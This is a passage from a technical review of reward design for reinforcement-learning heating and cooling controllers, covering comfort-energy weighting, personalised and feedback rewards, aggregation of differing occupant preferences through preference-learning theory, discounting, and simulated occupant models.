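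The all-or-nothing penalty is the extreme case, but it can work. In 2017, Brusey, Hintea and colleagues used it to train a controller for a simulated car in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*. The controller lost 1 point at every step in which the passenger's equivalent temperature, which combines air temperature, radiant heat and airflow, was outside 23 to 25 °C. The penalty was the same at 22.9 °C as at freezing point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller still learned to reach comfort from very hot and very cold starts. It kept the passenger comfortable 67% of the time using 0.77 kW, compared with 55% using 0.88 kW for the best hand-written controller.

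The curve also determines how the controller spreads discomfort over time. Ten hours at 0.1 °C outside the band receive the same total penalty as one hour at 1 °C under the linear term, a tenth as much under the squared term, and ten times as much under the all-or-nothing term. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues argue that a long, slight deviation is often better than a short, large one. Many occupants would probably agree, but the designer decides this for them by choosing the curve.

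### Measured effects of changing the weight

Manjavacas and colleagues trained controllers in Sinergym with comfort weights of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They used a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, each in a hot, a mixed and a cool climate. The controllers changed the thermostat settings every 15 minutes. For the data centre, "comfort" meant staying within the temperature range recommended for its equipment.

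More weight on comfort generally meant less time outside the band and more power use. Comfort improved most when the weight rose from 25% to 50%, and less with further increases. In the cool-climate office, however, comfort improved with hardly any extra energy. In two of the six cases, a weight of 100% gave slightly worse comfort than 75%. Further runs of the office case at 95%, 97% and 99% gave almost identical results, and the researchers concluded that the controller had reached a physical limit. Beyond that point, a larger weight can't help an occupant who is still uncomfortable.

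In the data centre, the trade-off was sharper. With equal weights in the cool climate, the trained controller used about 6% less power than a rule-based one, but it let the temperature go out of range 30% of the time, which the rule-based one almost never did. The deviations were mostly small, and in the hot climate none exceeded 0.7 °C. Manjavacas and colleagues judged equal weights best for the data centre in every climate. But changing the weight also changes how the score is calculated, so a designer comparing controllers trained with different weights has to look at energy and discomfort separately.

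Brusey and colleagues made their weight easier to interpret by expressing it as a trade, in which being comfortable for an extra 1% of the time was worth 300 W. When they varied this weight over a wide range, comfort and energy use mostly rose together, but the trend reversed at some settings. They attribute the reversals to policies that had not been learned well.

Controllers trained on the same reward formula can behave very differently depending on the learning algorithm. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* compared two algorithms this way. One cut energy use by 2.4% relative to a rule-based controller, with at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of steps. The other cut it by 27.6%, with violations in 37.8% of steps. The researchers attribute the gap to how the algorithms learn. Differences were much smaller in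 Liebeskind and colleagues' Brussels house, where the reward weighted comfort heavily, leaving any method less room to trade comfort for energy savings.

Changing the comfort band doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow it either. In the office simulation by Manjavacas and colleagues, the band moved from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C in June. The controller received the date as an input, but it adapted poorly, and in the mixed climate it let the temperature fall up to 2.4 °C below the new minimum. All these results come from simulations, so they show how controllers respond to a weight but not whether the people affected would have chosen it.

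### Why weights don't carry over between buildings

The break-even point depends on the power draw P, so the same weight implies different tolerances in different buildings. In the experiments by Manjavacas and colleagues, average power draw under the rule-based controller was 3,317 W for the office in the cool climate and 25,638 W for the data centre in the hot one. With ω = 0.5, λP = 0.0001 and λC = 1, the break-even point is 0.33 °C for the office and 2.6 °C for the data centre.

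The scaling constants can also differ between studies that use the same ω. In the mixed climate, the data centre's rule-based controller almost never left the temperature range, so nearly all of its penalty came from energy. It drew 17,548 W on average and scored −0.877 with ω = 0.5, which implies a λP of 0.0001. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues used the same building model, New York weather and ω, but set λP to 0.00005. If λC was 1 in both studies, the same "equal weights" allowed twice as much discomfort for each watt saved in the first study as in the second.

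The number of rooms also affects the size of the comfort term. The eight-zone home controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* adds up the discomfort in all its zones, so the term can be eight times as large as in a single room. The sum is not weighted by the number of people in each zone. Under the policy that saved more energy, the zone with the most occupants, eight people in 16 square metres, accumulated 10,713 degree-hours of discomfort in a year, while the median for the zones was 4,513. The researchers explain that a crowded room heats up quickly and the policy failed to anticipate it.

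Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, tried to find a single weight for 6,000 simulated buildings of six types. Their reward is

r = −(1/Z) Σ (T_z − T_target)² − w_E·E / τ_E

Z is the number of zones, T_z is the temperature in zone z, E is the energy used per square metre, and τ_E is the average energy use of a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate. The energy penalty therefore equals w_E whenever the controller being trained uses as much energy as that average, whether the building is a house or a medium-sized office. The comfort term needs no such correction because a degree is the same size in every building.

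The researchers describe w_E as the number of degrees that the conventional controller's energy use is worth. Because the comfort term is squared, w_E is actually in squared degrees. A w_E of 0.5 therefore equates that energy use with a deviation of about 0.7 °C, and a w_E of 5 with about 2.2 °C.

Normalization made the weights more comparable, but the same weight could still have different effects in different buildings. Taboga and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two types of building. In the medium office, temperatures barely changed across these weights. In the small office, the controllers trained with high weights switched the heating and cooling off. This is probably because τ_E adjusts for how much energy a building uses on average, but not for how far its temperature drifts when the controller uses less. At w_E = 5, a controller that uses no energy scores better than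 one that maintains perfect comfort with the conventional controller's energy use, provided the typical drift stays below 2.2 °C. Some buildings will meet that condition for much of the year and others almost never.

The researchers chose 0.5 because it produced no such failures in their test buildings. This criterion is reasonable for a benchmark setting, but it doesn't show what occupants would accept.

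### Can one adjustable number cover the differences between people?

A more ambitious proposal comes from Tecnalia, a research centre in the Basque Country. Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues, in *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, want a reward that works for any building, climate and pattern of use, with only one number to adjust:

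R = βC − (1 − β)E

C measures comfort on a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1. E is the cost of energy plus a charge for switching the equipment on and off. The researchers describe β as the price the user is willing to pay for comfort.

The reward counts comfort only when people are present, and it may give comfort less weight when only a few are. Reducing the weight this way disadvantages anyone working alone. If one person in a five-person office gets an occupancy factor of 0.2 and the comfort term is linear, that person's discomfort has to be five times greater than with a factor of 1 before heating increases the reward. When a building is empty for a long time, a separate rule can keep it warm enough to prevent frost and mould.

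The cost term, E, is a fraction of gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for local prices, so the reward adjusts to inflation and makes sense across currencies. The researchers set no upper limit on E, so that a sudden jump in fuel prices has its full effect on the reward. But GDP per person is a national average, so a cleaner and a surgeon on the same street would have the same E for the same heating. E also needs another constant to make it comparable in size to a comfort score near 1, because an hour of heating at €0.50 is only about one eighty-thousandth of a GDP per person of €40,000. The researchers leave the complete formula to future work and report no experiment.

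Does β absorb the differences between users? For one kind of difference it does. Suppose everybody has the same comfort curve and values a situation at C − aE, where a is larger for people who worry more about the bill. Setting

β = 1 / (1 + a)

gives each of them the right trade-off, because multiplying a whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. This covers a difference in household income, although someone still has to find out what a is for each user.

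β can also stand in for some differences in tolerance. Near the peak, a bell curve of width s falls by about x²/(2s²) when the temperature is x degrees from the ideal. Doubling the width therefore has the same effect as dividing β/(1 − β) by four. An easygoing person and a thrifty one can share a value of β as long as the room stays near their ideal temperature. Further out, the approximation fails, and the controller may treat one of them badly.

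Changing β can't reliably give each user their ideal temperature. Suppose the comfort curve peaks at 23 °C, halfway between Ana's favourite temperature of 21 °C and Ben's of 25 °C. In winter, warmer rooms take more energy to heat, so the best temperature is 23 °C when β = 1 and lower for any smaller β. No value gives Ben 25 °C. A suitable value might give Ana 21 °C, but only because saving energy in winter means a cooler room. In summer it means a warmer room, so the same β moves the temperature away from Ana's ideal and towards Ben's.

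β can represent willingness to pay and, approximately, tolerance, but not preferred temperature. If a designer estimated β from Ana's behaviour in winter, she would appear to care about money when she just likes a cool room. A change of activity causes the same problem, since exercise also shifts the ideal temperature. The designer can fix this by giving each user's comfort curve its own centre and width, but then the reward has three adjustable numbers instead of one.

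Some preferences need a new reward term. Brusey and colleagues note that some drivers would accept discomfort in exchange for a quieter fan, while others like to hear the fan because it reassures them that the system is working. A weight between comfort and energy can't distinguish these two kinds of driver. Brusey and colleagues suggest different reward functions for different types of user.

### Hard limits instead of weights

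A designer can set a limit D on average discomfort instead of weighting discomfort against energy use. The controller then minimizes energy use while staying within that limit. A limit of 0.2 °C means the same thing in every building, whereas the meaning of the weight ω depends on the size of the heater.

Training usually still involves a penalty on discomfort. A common method raises the penalty while average discomfort is above D and lowers it when the average is below D. The penalty does the same job as the ratio of the two weights, but the program finds it separately for each building. The designer only has to choose D, based on how much discomfort people will accept.

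A limit on the average still allows a few very bad hours. A limit that applies at every moment rules those out, but removing the last tenth of a degree of deviation can take a great deal of energy. Such a limit may also be impossible to meet, as when the controllers trained by Manjavacas and colleagues could not improve comfort any further. The designer then needs a second rule for what the controller should do.

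Another approach is to train with ordinary weights and check the finished policy against the limit. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does this for a band of 20 to 26 °C. The check estimates how strongly the next temperatures depend on the current conditions, the weather and the controller's actions. This estimate is used to calculate a buffer, the most that temperatures in an unseen situation could differ from those in the nearest recorded one. If every recorded temperature is inside the band by at least this buffer, the policy should always keep temperatures in the band once they are there.

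The policy passed with a margin of 2.003 °C, which means a buffer of about 1 °C. But the same policy had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of steps over the simulated year, so a guarantee of staying inside the band cannot have held under that year's conditions. The method may also underestimate the building's sensitivity, because it uses the largest response in the data and the true maximum may be larger. A designer should therefore compare any such certificate with the policy's record before relying on it.

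A simpler safeguard is to override the learned policy while the controller is running. Mulero Martínez and colleagues describe an earlier thermostat that switched to a fixed rule whenever the policy failed to keep occupants comfortable. This protects comfort more firmly than a weight in the reward does, provided the rule uses the right comfort band for the person in the room.

Designers also set hard limits on the settings a controller can choose, and these can rule out settings that some users need, whatever the reward. The controller in the eight-zone home can set the heating no higher than 23 °C. Ben needs at least 24 °C to be comfortable, so in winter no weight or comfort term can make the heating warm enough for him.

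## Deciding whether one reward can serve everyone

A "generic" reward can mean the same numbers for everyone, the same formula with different numbers for each person, or the same formula applied to each person's reactions. The claim that one reward suits all users may be true in one of these senses and false in another.

### Fixed, parameterised and feedback rewards

A fixed generic reward uses the same numbers for every user. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) uses one for a three-storey university building with offices, classrooms, a gymnasium and a cafeteria. The controller sets the temperature of the air that a central unit sends around the building. The comfort part of the reward depends on Δ, the gap in °F between that setting and the building's average preferred temperature. It is 1 / (Δ + 1) for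 gaps of up to 10 °F and −Δ for larger ones, so the score is 1 when the setting matches the average and 0.5 when it is one degree off.

The average can change over time, but at any moment it is the same for everyone in the building, including people lifting weights and people reading. The building had no occupancy measurements, so the thermostat in an empty office presumably counts as much as one in a full classroom. Some controllers still use fixed rewards, such as the eight-zone home controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*.

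A parameterised reward keeps the formula and changes the numbers for each user. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues, 2018), the comfort penalty depends on a minimum and a maximum acceptable temperature, which can differ between users because, as the paper puts it, the comfort range is "extremely subjective". The penalty is zero between the limits. Outside them it is

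3 × 1.3^(T − T_max) if the room is too warm

4 × 1.35^(T_min − T) if the room is too cold

At 23 °C, the penalty is 3.9 with Ana's limits of 20 and 22 °C, and 5.4 with Ben's limits of 24 and 26 °C. One of the trained controllers kept the room as close as possible to the lower limit, which would be about 20 °C for Ana and 24 °C for Ben, at the bottom of each person's comfort range. The values 3 and 4 and the growth rates are the same for everyone, so the reward accounts for each person's limits but not for how much that person minds the temperature crossing them.

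A feedback reward gets its information about the user from what the user does. The −1 for each change in the smart home that Suman and colleagues simulated is the simplest version. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* uses a more elaborate one, in which each override costs more if there were others in the previous four hours. With 15-minute steps, an earlier override i steps ago adds

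e − e^(i/16)

where e is about 2.72. An override 15 minutes ago adds 1.65, one two hours ago adds 1.07, and one four hours ago adds nothing. If someone is home and makes no change, the controller receives a small bonus.

The sum includes earlier overrides but not the current one, so after four quiet hours, a single override only loses the controller the small bonus it would otherwise have received. Someone who corrects the heating once every evening therefore hardly affects the reward. The same formula is much better at detecting someone who keeps adjusting the heating, because their repeated overrides affect the reward a great deal.

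### What happens when the controller can't tell who is home

Suppose a manufacturer trains one controller for many homes. Half of the simulated homes have an occupant with Ana's preferences, and half have one with Ben's. The reward always uses the occupant's own preferences, but nothing in the controller's state indicates who the occupant is. The controller therefore chooses the same temperature for both, the one with the highest average reward, even though the reward is personalized.

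With a penalty equal to the squared distance from each person's ideal temperature, the average penalty at temperature T is

½(T − 21)² + ½(T − 25)² = (T − 23)² + 4

The minimum is at 23 °C, one degree too warm for Ana and one degree too cold for Ben. The remaining 4 is the variance of the two ideal temperatures. No choice of T removes it, so it measures what the controller loses by not knowing who is home.

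If the penalty is instead the linear distance outside each person's band, the average between 22 and 24 °C is

½(T − 22) + ½(24 − T) = 1

Every temperature from 22 to 24 °C is equally good under this rule. Any energy penalty, however small, then breaks the tie in Ana's favour in winter and Ben's in summer, as it does with a shared band of 20 to 26 °C.

Now suppose there are three Anas for every Ben. Under the linear rule, each degree above 22 °C costs more for the Anas than it gains for the Bens, so the controller picks 22 °C. If the penalty is the squared distance outside the band, the average is

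¾(T − 22)² + ¼(24 − T)²

which is smallest at 22.5 °C. That is outside everybody's band, even though 22 °C would have satisfied three people out of four. The squared rule accepts this because it greatly reduces the largest discomfort, which is Ben's.

| Comfort penalty | Equal numbers | Three Anas to one Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the ideal | 23 °C | 22 °C |
| Linear distance outside the band | Anything from 22 to 24 °C | 22 °C |
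| Squared distance outside the band | 23 °C | 22.5 °C |
| All-or-nothing outside the band | Anything in either band | Anything from 20 to 22 °C |

A squared penalty pulls the controller's choice towards the mean of users' preferences, a linear penalty towards the median, and an all-or-nothing penalty towards the most common preference. A designer who picks a penalty for technical reasons, such as smoother training, is also choosing how to settle disagreements between users.

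The highest-scoring temperature also depends on whether the designer averages people's preferences or their scores. Naug and colleagues average the preferred temperatures first and then score the gap, so for equal numbers of Anas and Bens their formula would give its highest score at 23 °C. If the same formula scored each person separately and the designer averaged the results, 23 °C would get 0.22, while 21 °C and 25 °C would each get 0.56. The controller would then choose 21 °C or 25 °C, which fully satisfies one group and ignores the other's preference.

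The same arithmetic applies to one person whose preference changes with activity. If Ana wants 21 °C at her desk and 17 °C on her exercise bike, and the controller can't detect which she is using, it has to compromise between the two temperatures.

### Fitting one reward to everyone's votes

A designer may prefer to learn the reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Most of the theory about doing this when people's preferences differ comes from work on language models, whose developers often fit a single reward to many people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The same mathematics applies when people compare room temperatures.

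The usual method gives each option a a score u(a), called its utility, and assumes that people choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The program looks for the scores that best explain all the recorded choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies which scores the program finds when the choices depend on something it can't observe, called hidden context. The voter's identity is one example, and an occupant's activity could be another.

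The fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to another option, averaged over the other options. It depends on how often voters prefer the option, not how strongly.

Suppose 55% of the voters are Anas and 45% are Bens, and the options are 21, 23 and 25 °C. Everyone prefers the temperature closer to their ideal, so Anas rank the options 21, 23, 25 and Bens rank them in the opposite order. The cooler option in any pair therefore gets 55% of the votes.

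| Temperature | Average share of votes won | Mean squared distance from the ideal | Mean distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 0.55 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 23 °C | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 °C | 0.45 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The fitted utility is highest at 21 °C. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, 23 °C has a much lower average loss, but if discomfort grows in proportion to the distance, 21 °C is the best of the three. The votes are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these votes can always pick the better temperature. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average utility.

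In their own example, which has higher stakes, a chatbot for college applicants learns from customers who mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot stops mentioning the grants, which slightly benefits most users but deprives a few of information they need to afford college. A heating controller could make the same mistake if most occupants slightly preferred a cool bedroom and a few became ill in one.

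Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If all the Bens claim to like 23 °C best, every voter ranks it above 25 °C, since the Anas already do. The average share for 23 °C rises to 0.725 and it beats 21 °C, so the Bens get a room two degrees warmer by lying. The lie works if slightly more than 10% of all voters tell it.

Asking for ratings avoids part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report their utilities directly, a least-squares fit gives the average utility of each option. But they warn that this method gives extra influence to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. The designer also has to assume that Ana's "very uncomfortable" means the same as Ben's.

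Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility pooling can cost. They describe the single fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the option they like better. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

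(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable average. For most populations, it will probably deliver more.

The bound depends on having very little information about each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that with many comparisons from one person, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. Chatbot developers often have only a few anonymous votes per person. A thermostat manufacturer may have years of records from the same home, in which case it wouldn't have to pool them with records from other homes.

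### Disagreements that one score can't express

In the vote between 21, 23 and 25 °C, a set of scores fitted to one person can reproduce that person's choices almost perfectly, but no single set can reproduce the group's. The cooler temperature wins 55% of the vote in all three pairings. If the scores predict that 21 °C beats 23 °C slightly, and that 23 °C beats 25 °C by the same amount, they must also predict a larger win for 21 °C over 25 °C. The best fit predicts 53% for neighbouring temperatures and 57% for 21 °C against 25 °C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models may fit every individual and still fail to fit the population.

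The error here is small, but it can be much larger when options differ in more than temperature. Imagine three heating settings, one quiet, one cheap and one warm, and three occupants who rank them as follows:

- quiet, cheap, warm
- cheap, warm, quiet
- warm, quiet, cheap

Suppose two out of three people prefer a quiet setting to a cheap one, two out of three prefer the cheap one to a warm one, and two out of three prefer the warm one to the quiet one. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because the quiet setting would have to score higher than the cheap one, the cheap one higher than the warm one, and the warm one higher than the quiet one. Majority votes could not form such a cycle if the settings differed only in temperature and each person liked a setting less the farther it was from their ideal temperature.

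*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these same proportions to examine whether describing the options in more detail would help. A reward can give two options different scores only if its inputs distinguish them. The paper splits a fitted reward's error into embedding loss, which comes from treating different options as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from disagreements that no single score can express. More detail reduces embedding loss but can raise agreement cost, because it exposes more of these disagreements.

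In the heating example, suppose the reward has no noise input and can't distinguish the quiet setting from the warm one. It has to predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer warm. Adding a noise sensor lets the reward distinguish the two, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the best-fitting reward still gives all three settings the same score. The total error hasn't changed, and all of it is now agreement cost.

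Dong and colleagues also tested their theory on synthetic data and on three real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. An intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest error. In principle, extra detail can't make the best possible reward worse, because the scoring rule can ignore it. The increase in error at high levels of detail therefore probably comes from the practical difficulty of fitting the reward. For a building designer, this means that adding sensors to the room won't resolve a disagreement between people, though adding an input that identifies the person might.

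### What the impossibility result rules out

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for fitting one reward to a varied population. It says that the fitted reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the reward's inputs. The gap is larger for small groups and for groups with distinctive preferences.

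If 75% of voters are Anas, who always choose 21 °C over 25 °C, and the rest are Bens, who never do, then 21 °C wins 75% of the pooled comparisons. That is 25 percentage points below the rate among Anas and 75 above the rate among Bens. More data makes the 75% estimate more precise but doesn't reduce either gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated this with a language model and simulated voters from two groups. When the groups were equally represented in the training data, the reward predicted the first group's choices with an accuracy of 0.668 and the second's with 0.704. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 0.716 for the majority and 0.42 for the minority, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

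A designer could easily miss this failure. In the paper, overall accuracy fell from 0.686 to 0.568, but that figure counts the two groups equally. With the groups weighted ten to one, as in the training data, overall accuracy would have been 0.689, as good as before, even though the reward did worse than chance for one user in eleven.

The theorem applies only to a single reward fitted to pooled choices. Despite its name, it doesn't prove that no single policy can satisfy everyone. In another of the paper's experiments, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long. The paper's alternative, which learns a reward for each group and then improves the result for the worst-off group, produced reviews that were both positive and short. Whether to favour the worst-off group is a question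 of fairness that also arises in shared rooms. Ana and Ben are a harder case because their temperature bands don't overlap, and changing how the designer obtains the reward wouldn't fix that.

### When people value the future differently

So far, every user has had the same discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, but people may differ in this too. One person wants to be warm now, while another would accept a cold hour today for a warmer week. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that when users' discount factors differ, a fixed weighted sum of their rewards no longer combines their preferences consistently.

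Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.99, and the designer gives their returns equal weight. A reward t steps from now counts 0.9^t for Ana and 0.99^t for Ben. Ben's weight relative to Ana's is therefore

(0.99 / 0.9)^t = 1.1^t

It grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. After 7 steps it has nearly doubled, and after 24 it is almost ten times as large as at the start.

If discomfort is the squared distance from each person's ideal, and the controller can set any temperature at each step, the best joint plan for the two people starts at 23 °C and reaches 23.6 °C after 7 steps and 24.6 °C after 24. But a controller that starts again with equal weights at step 24 chooses 23 °C, so it doesn't carry out its original plan.

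Abandoning plans can leave an agent worse off. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever has a value of 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which has a value of 3.20, so the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But the calculation is the same every day, so the agent plays forever, which has a value of only 1.00.

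Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem asks the controller to rank uncertain outcomes consistently, to stick to its plans, and to be indifferent between two options whenever all the users are. The first and last requirements mean that the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. To stick to its plans, the controller also needs a discount factor γ of its own that satisfies

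w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

As long as both users count for something, this is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Letting the weights change solves this problem. The controller stores one extra number for each user and updates it at every step using that user's discount factor, to track how far the plan has moved towards Ben. This keeps the plan consistent, but Ben ends up with nearly all the influence simply because he is patient. Pitis proposes a compromise that gradually moves the weights back towards their current values, which makes the plan somewhat less consistent.

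Designers of building controllers usually avoid the contradiction by choosing one discount factor for the whole reward. That makes a fixed weighted sum possible, but it also means the designer has decided how patient everyone should be.

### When one formula is enough

A fixed reward can serve everyone if their comfort bands overlap and the controller can keep the room's temperature within the overlap. If Ana were comfortable from 20 to 23 °C and Ben from 22 to 26 °C, the designer would have to use the shared band of 22 to 23 °C rather than the combined range of 20 to 26 °C.

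Whether one reward can serve most people depends on how much their preferences vary compared with how much they tolerate, though in a large population a few people will always fall outside any shared band. Suppose ideal temperatures follow a bell curve and everyone accepts 1 °C either side of their ideal. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the average ideal temperature suits 95% of people. At 1 °C it suits 68%, and at 3 °C only 26%. Awalgaonkar and colleagues' rough estimate from field votes is closest to the 3 °C case.

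A fixed reward is also less risky if people have another way to get what they want. In the building that Naug and colleagues studied, local units heat or cool the air further to match each zone's thermostat. A poor choice by the central controller may waste energy, but the gymnasium and the offices can still have different temperatures.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a reward fitted to pooled comparisons to rank options by average utility. The hidden differences between voters must act like random noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. Momentary lapses of attention might satisfy this. The difference between Ana and Ben doesn't, because with squared discomfort, which of them is voting doesn't matter at 23 °C but matters a lot at 21 °C.

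The same paper offers a way to check for hidden context. The program estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, and a statistic called r² gives the share of the variation that the known inputs explain. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 on chatbot comparisons in which people judged only helpfulness. This fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed in comparisons in which people judged harmlessness, without marking which were which. A designer could calculate r² for comfort votes with and without the voter's identity as an input. A large difference would be a strong sign that people need different numbers.

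If users' preferences differ, a parameterised reward can still use one formula for everyone, provided that the formula includes every number that varies between users and the controller's state includes either those numbers or some other way to identify the user. These numbers can come from a settings screen, or the controller can learn them over time. A feedback reward, which is based on users' reactions, needs less information in advance, but it works equally well for everyone only if equally uncomfortable people react in similar ways.

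Even one person's preferences may not fit into a single number. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two options are incomparable, which is different from saying that they are equally good. Someone choosing between a cold, cheap night and a warm, expensive one might reasonably give that answer. The method then learns a separate reward for each objective instead of forcing a choice.

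Some parts of a reward should be the same for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a universal policy may be better where safety matters more than individual taste. Ana and Ben can have different comfort bands and weights on energy, but the limit that keeps the pipes from freezing should be the same in both homes.

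## Building simulated people with different preferences

To find out how well a reward works for Ana and Ben, a designer has to test it on people like them. Ouf, Park and Gunay (2020), in *A simulation-based method to investigate occupant-centric controls*, propose doing this in simulation first, because trials in real buildings can take a long time. The designer also knows exactly what simulated people want. But a controller trained on simulated people can learn to suit them, so any mistake in how they behave can carry over into the controller.

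### What a simulated person needs

A simulated person needs preferences, a daily routine of activities, a rule for when to act on discomfort, and some ways of adapting.

Petre split a simulated car user's rule for acting into three parts: how likely the person is to change something when uncomfortable, which control they pick (temperature, blower or vent), and what value they choose. The likelihoods came from a field experiment with 49 trials.

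People who are uncomfortable may open a window or adjust the thermostat, but they may also change their clothes or have a hot drink, as the *Best practices guidebook on advanced occupant modeling* points out. In a room at 22 °C, the real Ben might turn up the heating or fetch a blanket. If the simulated Ben can't fetch a blanket, all his discomfort leads to overrides, and the controller gets more feedback than the real Ben would give. Deng and Chen modelled the occupant as a learning program that adjusts both the thermostat and clothing.

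### Changing the inputs of a comfort formula

The easiest way to get some variety is to keep one comfort formula and vary its inputs. Liu, Wu and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing HVAC energy management through multi-zone occupant-centric approach*, did this with PMV for a simulated five-zone office. They started from a timetable of how many people were present and how active they were, with everyone walking about at opening time, lunch and closing time. Metabolic rates ranged from 1 for sitting quietly to 2 for walking. Clothing insulation depended on the outdoor temperature at 6 a.m., from 1 clo below −5 °C to about 0.55 clo at 15 °C and 0.46 clo at 26 °C and above. They then added normally distributed noise to each value at each time.

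This makes the office less predictable, but it doesn't necessarily create people with different needs. If the random amounts are independent from one step to the next, they mostly cancel out over a day, so everyone is the same on average. People in the same zone also have the same clothing and activity levels. Liu and colleagues explain that EnergyPlus, the building simulator they used, is limited in how it can represent individuals.

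For lasting differences, the designer has to draw a second random amount once for each person and keep it:

x(i, t) = m(t) + b(i) + e(i, t)

Here m(t) is the shared timetable, b(i) is person i's lasting difference from it, and e(i, t) is variation that comes and goes. If x is the ideal temperature and m is 23 °C, Ana's b is −2 and Ben's is +2. A controller can learn b from experience but can't predict e, so the size of b relative to e limits how much personalization can achieve.

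Since PMV has no input for preference, the designer can only make Ben want 25 °C by pretending that he is lightly dressed or barely moving. Some simulators also use metabolic rate to calculate how much a person's body warms the room, so a false rate can make that calculation wrong. It is simpler to give each person their own target PMV, or a comfort band with its own centre and width. But a band only describes when Ben is uncomfortable, so the designer still has to decide what Ben does about it.

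### Types drawn from thermostat records

Thermostat records are evidence of what people do when they are uncomfortable. Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024) used winter records from 701 homes in Quebec in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*. They grouped the homes by the indoor temperature when people overrode the thermostat, and found that two groups described the data best.

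| Type | Usual setting | Turns the heating up at | Turns it down at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 21 to 21.5 °C | 21.0 °C | 22.0 °C |
| Tolerant | 19 to 20 °C | 19.2 °C | 20.4 °C |

These temperatures are group averages, and neither type resembles Ben. Even the warmer type turns the heating down at around 22 °C, two degrees before Ben becomes comfortable.

Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, had already modelled these two types with a formula for the probability of an override. In the hour after the room is at temperature T, it is

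p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

The numbers a and b come from the records. For turning the heating up, they differ between the two types and across three periods of the day (night, midday, and mornings and evenings together). In an invented example with a = 18 and b = −1, the probability is 2% at 22 °C, 12% at 20 °C and 50% at 18 °C. A second model predicts whether the change will be larger or smaller than 0.5 °C, and was right about 80% of the time. The new setting lasts four hours before the usual schedule returns.

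Kaspar and colleagues put these occupants in ten simulated houses in CityLearn, five of each type. The building models came from Vermont, where the climate and construction are similar. A separate reinforcement-learning controller ran each house's heat pump. It trained on the winters of 2020 and 2021, and the test covered January to March 2022. In 25 periods of high demand, each lasting three or four hours, the thermostat setting dropped by about 1.1 °C to relieve the electricity grid. The reward included a comfort penalty only when the room was more than 2 °C below the setting.

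The researchers ran the test in two ways, one assuming that people are content within 2 °C of the setting and never intervene, and the other letting them override. The table shows the savings compared with ordinary heating on a fixed schedule.

| Saving | Assumed content within 2 °C | Allowed to override |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in high-demand periods | 22% | 17% |
| Electricity over three months | 11% | 8% |
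| Electricity cost over three months | 15% | 10% |

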